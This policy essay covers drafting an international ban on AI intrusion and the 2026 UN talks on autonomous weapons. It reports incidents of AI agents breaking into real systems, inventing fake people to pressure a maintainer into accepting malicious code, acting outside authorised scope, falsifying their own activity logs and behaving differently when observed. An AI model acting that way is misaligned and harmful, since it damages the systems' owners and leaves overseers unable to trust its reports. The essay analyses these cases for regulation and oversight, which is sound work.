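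Drafters must also decide whether a red line covers developing AI systems, deploying them, using them, or all three. Covering only systems on the market would leave researchers free to experiment, but it would have missed about 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The EU's AI Act has this problem because it exempts "research, testing and development" before a system reaches the market. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but it is unclear whether it still applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

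A red line that bans only use would also fail to cover the attack, because nobody ordered it. Banning development of the ability itself would take away security teams' tools.

The best option is probably to cover *running* an AI system, whether for training, testing or everyday use, and to define the prohibition by what the running system does. The drawback is late enforcement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that regulators can test for a capability before release but can enforce a rule on uses only after somebody has broken it. The repaired text therefore also needs some duties that apply before a violation.

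A drafter can check this step by taking a real incident and asking who did the prohibited thing. If nobody did, the text has left out an act.

### 2. Define the system by what it does

A red line could be limited to the most advanced AI, which regulators often identify by the computation used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a former US executive order required reports above 10²⁶, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). One advantage is that a company can work out before training whether it will cross such a limit. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, a problem experts raised at a closed London meeting described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

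Unsophisticated attacks can also do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. A red line against "novel" or "advanced" attacks would not have covered any of these incidents.

But a functional definition can be too broad. A ban on AI systems accessing any computer without its owner's written permission would cover an assistant that reads a shop's public web page to compare prices. The wording should instead refer to getting past a technical restriction, such as a password.

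An AI red line must also cover trickery. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an agent it was testing had tried to put malicious code into a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent invented several fake people to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. If the maintainer had agreed, users would have installed the code themselves, and the agent would not have needed to get past any passwords.

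"AI system" also needs a functional definition, such as software that uses a trained model to choose its own actions. This excludes computer viruses that follow a fixed script, but criminal law already covers those. The definition has failed if the red line prohibits only the more intelligent of two systems that do the same thing to the same victim.

### 3. Use "or" in the ban and "and" in the exceptions

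Under the cluster munitions treaty, a weapon must meet five conditions to escape the ban. California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, instead sets conditions that a risk or incident must meet to be covered. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report certain safety incidents to the state. Loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

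The Hugging Face attack tested that definition. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a California emergency services official told legislators in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The agency's spokesperson said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reason to exclude a stolen laptop, but not a days-long attack on another company by hundreds of agents.

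The gap was deliberate. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to "those that actually result in harm". New York's bill was wider when San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* described it, and would have counted an incident that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A state can define reportable incidents widely because filing a report burdens a company far less than giving up a product.

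Even in a short phrase, the word "and" can narrow a red line. One sample red line from the World Economic Forum (2025) forbids AI to conduct "unauthorized and improper monitoring" of other people. Read strictly, this permits unauthorised monitoring as long as somebody can argue that it was proper.

It is better for the ban to count an intrusion even if it was unintended, and to let the company's carelessness affect only the penalty. Drafters may want to require intent so that a company doesn't break the ban by accident. But Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration mistake. If the ban applied only to an AI that knew its target was real, several of those break-ins would be hard to cover, and a developer could avoid the ban by telling every model that nothing is real.

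Cumulative conditions belong in the exception for authorised testing. The owner must have given permission beforehand, the permission must identify the computers and actions it covers, and the AI system must stay within it. In AISI's exercise, the agents stayed in scope in 112 of 122 runs, and the exception would protect only those 112. Each further condition would make the exception stricter, so drafters should avoid adding paperwork requirements that would make an honest tester who forgot a form count as an intruder.

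### 4. Replace absolute terms with degrees that someone can test

The hollow text covers only intrusions that involve no human "at any stage" and that "cannot be stopped". The easiest fix for an absolute term like these is to delete it. The intrusion ban doesn't need a condition on human involvement, because a victim's losses are the same whether or not a person typed the first instruction.

Requiring operators to be able to stop an AI system works better than banning only systems that can't be stopped. The text can set a time limit for stopping every running copy, and inspectors can check compliance with a drill. Inspectors should also measure how long operators take to notice a problem. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its security alert, but the misbehaviour had begun three days earlier.

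Some texts, like many proposals on military AI, rely on a person to approve the AI's decisions. The Future Society's experts warned that it is hard to tell whether that person is reviewing the decisions or just rubber-stamping them. One test would be to mix some obviously wrong requests in with the real ones and count how many the reviewer rejects.

Vague terms need numbers to trigger action. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that "meaningful uplift", a phrase companies use for help with biological weapons, lacks the figures needed for consistent enforcement. OpenAI defines severe harm partly as the death or grave injury of "thousands of people", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this definition for not specifying how many thousands.

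A numerical threshold can become a loophole. If a ban began at $1 billion of damage, an attack that cost its victims $900 million would be legal under it. The ban should therefore depend on plain facts, such as whether the owner gave permission, and numbers should mostly decide which systems need extra precautions. Drafters can test whether a term is precise enough by giving the same evidence to two evaluators working independently. If the evaluators reach different answers, the term needs to be more precise.

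### 5. Leave no case without a rule

An AI red line can leave some activities neither permitted nor prohibited, as China's scheme does. For example, a rule might permit authorised testing and prohibit breaking into a stranger's network, but not cover an agent that practises on the company's computers with a live internet connection, or one that maps other people's networks without entering them.

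The drafter has to choose a default for such cases. Criminal law normally permits whatever it doesn't forbid, which lets people know what they may do but leaves new dangers without a rule. Forbidding whatever the text doesn't permit would stop much harmless research. A better default for dangerous technology is to treat anything neither permitted nor prohibited as *regulated*, meaning people may do it if they meet certain duties.

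A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, suggests defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This is sensible, but case studies take time, so the default has to apply in the meantime.

The duties must be the same for all parties and specific enough to check. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends setting an AI system's permitted purposes and authority in advance and breaking the general rule into smaller ones that people can verify. It also proposes that software block an AI's riskiest actions before they take effect outside the system.

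The incidents of 2026 suggest that rules on intrusion should require containment, live monitoring and prompt reporting. Anthropic didn't know that its test machines could reach the internet. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The middle of the three classes will still set no real limits if two governments can read the finished text and disagree about which class a case belongs to, or if each country can decide for itself what "regulated" means.

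### 6. Choose between a general criterion and measured thresholds

Drafters could use a general purpose criterion, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, to ban every intrusion except those done with permission. Alternatively, they could restrict every AI system that scores above a set threshold on a test.

The criterion covers unforeseen cases better than a list does. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that lists of prohibited cases are always incomplete, because dangerous requests can take an unlimited number of forms and regulators add each new one only after it appears. But a criterion is mostly enforced after something has gone wrong, while a threshold can require precautions beforehand, provided that people agree on what to measure.

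AI companies have not agreed. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the policies of three leading developers on AI that can carry out cyberattacks:

- OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on ability. A model crosses it if, for example, it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets".
- Google DeepMind's threshold depends on results. A model must give enough help with attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".
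- Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped the category from its policy, though it continued to test for the ability.

The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, which companies could exceed if they wished. They begin by estimating the expected harm from each kind of attack:

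*expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success*

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed in 2 per cent of them, and cause $100,000 of damage with each success. The expected harm is $2 million. If an AI model lets them make 3,000 attempts and succeed in 4 per cent, the expected harm rises to $12 million, an increase of $10 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. Restricted access lowers the estimate, and publishing the model for anyone to copy can raise it.

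The method makes companies' claims comparable, but its numbers are uncertain, and Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrative. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which they treat as a lower bound. If negotiators set a limit at 1 per cent of annual damage, it would be $5 billion based on the $500 billion estimate and $166 million based on the FBI figure. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number.

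Their formula also deals with misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause harm. A model that nobody outside the company can use would presumably get a very low estimate, yet copies of such a model attacked Hugging Face.

The repaired red line should therefore use both methods, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The general criterion determines what is prohibited, and a threshold determines which AI systems need containment and monitoring. The threshold could be the share of a simulated company network that a model can take over. The test must specify who is using the model and what the result is compared with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that company policies often leave unclear whether the user is a novice or an expert. Many also compare new models with earlier AI, so each small increase in danger can look acceptable. Comparing what a person can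 do with the model to what the same person could do without AI avoids this problem.

Any threshold will go out of date. It may become too narrow as models learn methods that the test doesn't measure, or too broad as they improve until nearly every product on sale exceeds the limit. So the text must name somebody to update the threshold. Starting in 2027, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise which models the law covered, according to a California Assembly analysis. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power over the definition of a large developer, another Assembly analysis shows.

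In a treaty, a technical committee could do this by a two-thirds vote every six months. The committee should be able to extend the duties to more systems on its own, but it should need approval from a full meeting of the parties to exempt any. If the committee falls behind, the damage is limited because the ban on intrusion doesn't depend on the threshold.

### 7. Decide who must prove that a system falls outside

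When an AI system has broken into a computer, its operator should have to prove that it had permission. An honest operator can easily do this by producing the agreement. Making a regulator prove instead that nobody gave permission would protect companies from false accusations, but the regulator would need evidence that the companies hold.

Proof before release is much harder. The post on the OECD's site argues that developers should have to demonstrate with high confidence that their systems will never cross a red line, as nuclear operators must do for accidents. It acknowledges that developers of many current systems "probably" cannot do this and would have to build AI differently. Requiring such proof before any AI agent can run would prohibit a large part of the industry at once, and governments would probably respond by weakening the standard of proof, even though the post may be right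 about what safety requires. A more achievable rule would require developers to prove they can contain, watch and stop a system, and accept that some risk remains.

Regulators also need a way to find out what happened. Brando Benifei, a leading member of the European Parliament on AI, said of the Hugging Face attack that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. METR had access to OpenAI and praised its openness, but the two had agreed on a limited scope that excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

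Even complete records can be unreliable. METR found that about 7 per cent of the agents in its data had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The tests were small and obvious, and METR couldn't rule out subtler cases. Operators should therefore keep logs where the AI can't reach them and compare them with independent evidence. AISI discovered its own incident through such evidence, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving the network.

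*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a single weak point matters so much because a cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of cheating in registered data centres but only 10 per cent on hidden computers, a careful cheat will use hidden computers and have a 10 per cent chance of being caught.

Whistleblower programmes help because employees may know about any of these methods. But a definition that is too narrow for reporting can also leave employees unprotected when they warn about smaller incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists the law's high threshold, fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, among its limitations.

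### 8. Run a coverage test before agreeing the text

The first seven steps produce a draft like this:

> 1. No party shall carry out AI intrusion, and each party shall prohibit everyone under its jurisdiction from doing so.
> 2. AI intrusion occurs when an AI system, at any stage of its development or use, does or attempts any of the following without permission:
>    - getting past a technical restriction on access to a computer system;
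>    - tricking a person or program into running harmful code on a computer system; or
>    - damaging or disabling a computer system.
> 3. It does not matter whether anyone ordered the intrusion, or what anyone told the AI system about its surroundings.
> 4. Permission is valid only if the computer system's owner gave it in advance, it identifies the systems and actions it covers, and the AI system stays within it. The operator must prove all three.
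> 5. Anyone who runs an AI system that exceeds the agreed threshold, or that has ever attempted an intrusion, shall contain it, monitor it while it runs, be able to stop every copy within the agreed time, and report any attempted intrusion within 72 hours.
> 6. A technical committee shall review the test and the threshold every six months. It may extend the duties in paragraph 5 by a two-thirds vote, but only a meeting of the parties may reduce them.

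Before anyone agrees to a red line, its drafters should list real and foreseeable cases, decide which ones the text ought to catch, and only then test the wording against them. If they test the wording first, they will be tempted to call every result correct.

The table applies the ban to nine cases. The first three happened in 2026. The hired tester, the bank assistant and the malware scanner are examples of ordinary work that a red line shouldn't stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, such a scanner automatically installed a malicious package that Claude had published, and Claude used this to get into the systems of the security company that owned the scanner. The final column includes two amendments explained below.

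| Case | Should the ban catch it? | Hollow text | Repaired draft | Draft after amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude breaks into a real company after its developer says everything is simulated | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent tries to put malicious code into a public project, and a person refuses it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A gang tells an AI to break into a bank and steal money | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
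| A spy agency has an AI explore a rival country's power grid from inside | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A security firm's AI breaks into the network of a client that hired it | No | No | No | No |
| An automatic scanner installs public software packages to look for malware | No | No | No | No |
| An assistant logs in to its user's bank account at the user's request | No | No | Yes | No |
| Police with a warrant use AI to disable a network of hijacked computers | No | No | Yes | No |
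| **Correct catches** | | **0** | **5** | **5** |
| **Misses** | | **5** | **0** | **0** |
| **False alarms** | | **0** | **2** | **0** |

The hollow text catches nothing, yet it gets four of the nine cases right. It would look perfect to someone who counted only false alarms, because it raises none. Drafters should therefore count misses and false alarms separately instead of combining them into one score.

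The repaired draft covers all five intrusions, but it also covers two cases it shouldn't. It covers the assistant because the assistant gets past a password without permission from the bank that owns the computer. Drafters can fix this by letting account holders give an AI permission to do anything they may do themselves.

Fixing the police case is riskier, because a general exception for law enforcement would let a government authorise its own hackers, much as some governments stretched the same exception in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The exception could instead apply only when a court in the country where the computer is located has issued a warrant identifying the computer and the action. Police could then disable hijacked machines at home, but a spy agency would need permission from a court in the country it was spying on. Police would also have to wait for foreign courts when the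 machines are abroad.

With both changes, the text classifies all nine cases correctly, but the drafters had those cases in front of them when they rewrote it, so somebody else should now supply new ones. For example, an AI could telephone a clerk, pretend to be the manager and persuade the clerk to email the customer list. Customers would lose control of their data, but the text would miss this case because the AI wouldn't have bypassed a technical restriction, run any code or damaged anything. The drafters should decide deliberately whether to extend the ban to cover it or leave it to the law on fraud.

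### Objections to the repaired text

Participants in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about red lines for AI that does AI research. One thought that drawing them too early could "handicap beneficial development". Another pointed out that self-improvement is hard to define, since even an ordinary compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, makes software better.

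This is a good reason not to copy the intrusion text word for word for other dangers. Breaking into someone's computer is a recognisable act with a victim who could have given or refused permission, and self-improvement has neither feature. The intrusion text bans no model or field of research, but it does put a burden on developers of capable systems. Evaluators may also learn less from a contained test, because it is less realistic than one with internet access. They could still use the internet where needed, but would have to control which addresses an agent can reach, as AISI now plans to do.

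A test can also miss what a model is able to do. The Future Society's experts noted that models sometimes behave differently when they can tell they're being observed. AISI had switched off safety filters and allowed internet access to see its models' full abilities, and it still didn't anticipate how severe their behaviour would be. Tests may also miss what agents can do together, because most examine one agent at a time. As a group, the agents in the OpenAI exercise achieved things that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have done alone. The agreed test should therefore also examine large groups.

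No test will find everything, so the draft doesn't rely on testing alone. Paragraph 5 applies to any system that has attempted an intrusion, whatever its score, and the ban in paragraph 1 covers untested systems too. A model that has hidden its abilities could still do serious damage the first time it uses them. The committee can reduce that risk by setting the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous.

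The objection that states won't sign anything binding is harder to answer. The Future Society's experts expected governments to avoid binding limits and to claim, in the name of national security, that superficial human oversight was enough. They mostly favoured smaller steps through existing laws, government purchasing and model legislation that countries could adapt. Those steps could use the same definition, which would give a company that sold to several governments a reason to follow it everywhere.

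Spying is the most likely obstacle to a treaty. If states exempted intrusions that their own agencies had ordered, either in the text or by a reservation when they joined, the ban would catch four of the five intrusions instead of all five. How the exemption is worded matters more than whether it exists. An exemption for "national security" could also excuse a company that was testing models for the army when its agents escaped. Limiting the exemption to intrusions that a state agency ordered, against a target that the agency named, would avoid this, and the ban would apply again if the agency's AI went on to attack a computer that nobody had chosen.

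## Negotiating the text and recording who has endorsed it

A draft that passes every coverage test can still lose its content in negotiation, even if its definition survives. In September 2026 the GGE agreed on a wide definition of LAWS, but on the last day its members deleted several of the duties meant to apply to those weapons.

### What the expert group's text lost

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then produced a series of drafts. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates at one session were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. At the same session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Reaching Critical Will's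 *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* says the parties' annual meeting two months later lasted 31 minutes and dealt mainly with administrative matters.

When the final session opened on 31 August 2026, the draft had a definition in paragraph 25 and prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34. The ICRC (2026) asked states to keep both and warned that the definition "must not be weakened or reduced in scope". The definition stayed largely intact, and one late change widened it by requiring only that a weapon's components operate together. According to EJIL: Talk!, the chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one but avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Avoiding such terms helps states reach consensus, but the disagreement may return when somebody has to apply the text.

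The duties fared worse. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to the investigation, American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. They did much of this in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the staff of other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that the revisions took up the final 15 hours.

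Suppose an army has a drone that identifies tanks well in sunshine but badly in fog. The drone is a LAWS under the agreed definition, but the text no longer requires it to work predictably and reliably, though the general law of war still applies to anyone who uses it. The deletions are partly defensible, since nobody had agreed how to measure "predictable". However, a negotiator who objects to a vague word can propose a test for it instead of removing the duty.

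The American position is odd because, according to 谭, the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contained several provisions similar to the ones that disappeared. President Trump had ordered a new version in June 2026, but the government had not published it by late September. The United States may have wanted to avoid an international commitment to rules it was about to rewrite.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the final text understated the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations. The decision on whether to negotiate fell to the CCW's Review Conference in November.

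### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

States had two proposals for a negotiating mandate before the conference. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

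On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so the vote doesn't show that 163 governments wanted binding law.

The conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a protocol by 2028, but the wording weakened from Thursday onwards. The table follows the account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), from the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

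| When | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the task and its result were in doubt |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
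| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | A treaty became likely, not certain |
| Later that night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a protocol disappeared |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The legal form was open, but the instrument still had to restrict something |
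| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions | The instrument no longer had to restrict anything |

The conference adopted the mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" shortly before 5:00.

Russia was mainly responsible for the last two cuts. It refused to accept "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well. Delegates heard that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Løvold blames both countries for weakening the text. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian the American delegates were looking for a compromise while Russia was filibustering. The public accounts don't identify who proposed each change, and the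 pro-treaty majority made several of the concessions itself, hoping to win the two countries over.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" attracted the most attention but probably mattered least. In 2019, on a Russian initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. That committee's mandate named a convention as the result, whereas the CCW's mandate doesn't name a protocol.

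Negotiators can judge such a change by identifying the weakest document that would still satisfy the sentence. A voluntary handbook that repeats the existing law of war would satisfy the final mandate. It would not have satisfied the 2:00 version, which required prohibitions and restrictions, and no voluntary code would have satisfied Schialer's version. Negotiators could run this test before a conference, so that they already know which words they can give up when talks run late into the night. They should also keep a public log of every change and who asked for it, and run the coverage test again before they adopt anything.

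### What China did in November

Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report lists China among the states that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol", along with Iran and European and NATO countries. No account of September or November names China as a source of the deletions. China was more accommodating than Russia or the United States, at least on the legal form.

However, "support or willingness" covers a wide range of positions. The same summary lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among the countries that resisted binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, although all four belong to NATO. A government can be willing to discuss a protocol while hoping for something weaker. China also had less to fear from a protocol than the other major powers did, if it still expected the ban to contain its five conditions. Its position in November is therefore some evidence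 of the legal force it would accept, but not of which weapons it would give up.

### What the mandate to 2028 leaves open

The GGE will meet in 2027 and 2028 and recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will prohibit anything, and any party can still veto the result.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". That description has some merit, because the 2023 mandate asked only for "elements of an instrument" and the new one asks for the instrument itself. Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function. But Løvold reported that before the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that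 didn't specify what it would produce, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". The adopted mandate is open to this objection because it doesn't specify the instrument's legal form.

### Choosing where to negotiate

States that want more than this have three main choices: stay in the CCW, ask the General Assembly to convene negotiations that can end in a vote, or write a treaty among themselves. A treaty generally binds only the states that join it, so none of these lets a majority bind a country against its will. The choice of forum does determine who can block the text from being adopted.

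| Forum | Who can stop the text | Cost in participation | Cost in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW, by consensus | Any party | Low among its 128 parties, though others are left out | High, because the least willing party sets the limit |
| General Assembly process, by vote | A large enough minority | Opponents may stay out, though some join later | Moderate, depending on how hard supporters try to win opponents over |
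| Treaty among the willing | Only the states that choose to take part | High at first, usually including the largest military powers | Low, if supporters set the entry conditions |

Consensus does not guarantee that every country can take part. Bot Mutiny reports that on the last day in November, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several countries that are not members of the convention.

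A vote in the General Assembly can rescue a text that consensus has blocked, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Russia never signed, and the United States signed but did not ratify. The vote didn't restore anything that supporters had already conceded in the hope of consensus. A group that expects to end up in the Assembly should therefore go there before making its last concessions, or submit an earlier draft there.

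For the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, by contrast, the UN General Assembly convened a conference that could decide by vote. In 2017 the conference adopted a complete ban by 122 votes to 1, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. The landmine and cluster munition treaties, which supporters negotiated among themselves, also have strong texts, but China, Russia and the United States have not joined them.

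On autonomous weapons, supporters could let the GGE continue its work until 2028 and open a second negotiation elsewhere. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition and nuclear treaties, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. But some of the 163 governments that voted for negotiations in the CCW might not join talks in another forum, and China has called the CCW the most appropriate forum.

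A major power's absence from a treaty matters less if it would have signed only a text with no real limits. Such an absence would still matter more for AI red lines than it did for landmines, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI systems. A treaty without those two countries could still bind companies that sell or run AI in its members' territory, but it couldn't stop a dangerous experiment in California or Beijing.

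### Narrowing a treaty after its adoption

A state can also narrow a good text for itself when it joins. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for treaties, defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", by which a state means to exclude or modify the legal effect of some provisions. Article 19 allows a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty permits only certain others, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

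The United States made a reservation when it joined the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009. It reserved the right to ignore the protocol's limits on incendiaries near civilians "where it is judged that such use would cause fewer casualties" or less collateral damage than other weapons. Its reason was serious. Bombing a biological weapons plant in a city with ordinary explosives could scatter the germs, while great heat may kill them. But the reservation isn't limited to such plants, and the United States makes the judgement itself.

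Several European governments objected that the reservation conflicted with the protocol's purpose. Such objections often change little in practice. Under Article 21, if the objecting state still accepts the other as a treaty partner, the provisions the reservation concerns do not apply between the two "to the extent of the reservation". A state that does not object within twelve months is normally treated as having accepted the reservation. Lawyers disagree about the effect of a reservation that conflicts with a treaty's purpose, and many treaties give no court the power to decide.

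In an interpretive declaration, a state says what it takes a treaty's words to mean. This can be helpful, as when China accepted a reading of "primarily" that closed a loophole in the landmine protocol. It can also hide a reservation. Suppose states adopt a broad ban on autonomous weapons, and a government joins with a declaration that it "understands" the term to mean weapons with all five of China's characteristics. The declaration would remove nearly all of the ban's effect for that government, so it would be a reservation under the Vienna definition, whatever the government called it.

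National definitions are harder to spot because a state can adopt them years later, in its own laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, yet a 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty, but officials usually follow domestic law. Under the AI intrusion ban in the previous section, a parliament could define "AI system" as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the country's police would then ignore models trained with fewer.

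Drafters can limit all this with a few clauses, most of which already exist in other treaties:

- A ban on reservations, as in the landmine and cluster munition treaties. The drawback is that a state with one small problem may stay out altogether.
- A rule on declarations. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows them only if they don't purport to exclude or modify the treaty's legal effect.
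- A collective decision on reservations, where the treaty allows any. Under the UN convention on racial discrimination, a reservation counts as incompatible if at least two-thirds of the parties object. That is a high bar, and a new treaty could set a lower one.
- A duty to report national laws, including the definitions in them. The landmine treaty requires reports on national implementing measures, which other parties can compare with the treaty.
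- A body that can settle the meaning of a term by vote, as the chemical weapons treaty's members did for "law enforcement".

### How the campaign listed China

Before a treaty exists, campaigners and journalists track which governments support it. In the Wareham report on the April 2018 session, the campaign counted China among 26 states that wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons, but added an asterisk and a note that China would ban only their use.

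The asterisk was accurate but easy to omit. It appears beside China's name in the report's alphabetical list of the 26 states, but not in the chronological list that follows or in a footnote near the beginning that names the same 26. Anyone who copied either of those lists would have recorded China as an ordinary supporter.

The note also covered only the acts China would ban. In its briefing for delegates, the campaign described the weapons as systems that identify, select and attack targets without meaningful human control. China's paper for the same session used its five conditions instead. The list didn't show that the campaign and China were calling for bans on very different sets of weapons.

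The campaign's partners kept the qualification for some time. In a 2020 survey of country positions, Human Rights Watch, where Wareham worked, counted 30 states in favour of a ban and marked China "use only". This was clearer than an asterisk because it put the qualification next to China's name, but it still left out China's narrow definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons.

Later counts mostly measured different things. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign's monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument and 76 that support negotiating on the basis of the GGE's text. Some of the 76 have not explicitly supported a binding instrument. During the Review Conference the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but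 Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, and being open to a treaty is a weaker commitment than supporting it.

The 76 governments endorsed versions of the text from between May 2025 and the morning of 31 August 2026, before the late deletions. Unless they were asked again, it would be wrong to say that 76 states had endorsed the version the GGE adopted on 4 September.

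### A record with five entries

A better record would keep five things apart for each government: the acts it would ban, its definition, the exceptions it wants, the legal force it would accept, and its conduct. Whoever keeps the record could follow this procedure:

1. Copy the government's exact words in the original language, with the date and the version of the draft they refer to.
2. Fill in each entry separately. Where the government has said nothing, write "not stated".
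3. Send the government the completed entry and ask about the gaps. Publish the question even if no answer comes.
4. Apply the government's definition to the fixed list of cases in the coverage test, and put the result beside its name.
5. After every vote, statement or new draft, add a dated line and keep the old ones.

For China, the record would look like this in December 2026.

| Entry | What China has said or done | What remains unclear |
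|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | 2018: use only, not development or production. 2022: "prohibit such weapons systems" | Whether the 2022 wording includes building and storing them |
| Definition | 2022: all five characteristics together, which cover none of the eight weapons in the coverage test. 2026: did not block the GGE's wider definition of LAWS | Whether China still holds to the five conditions for the ban itself |
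| Exceptions | 2022: would leave "acceptable" weapons to national measures and asked for separate treatment of defensive ones | How China would treat weapons that are neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" |
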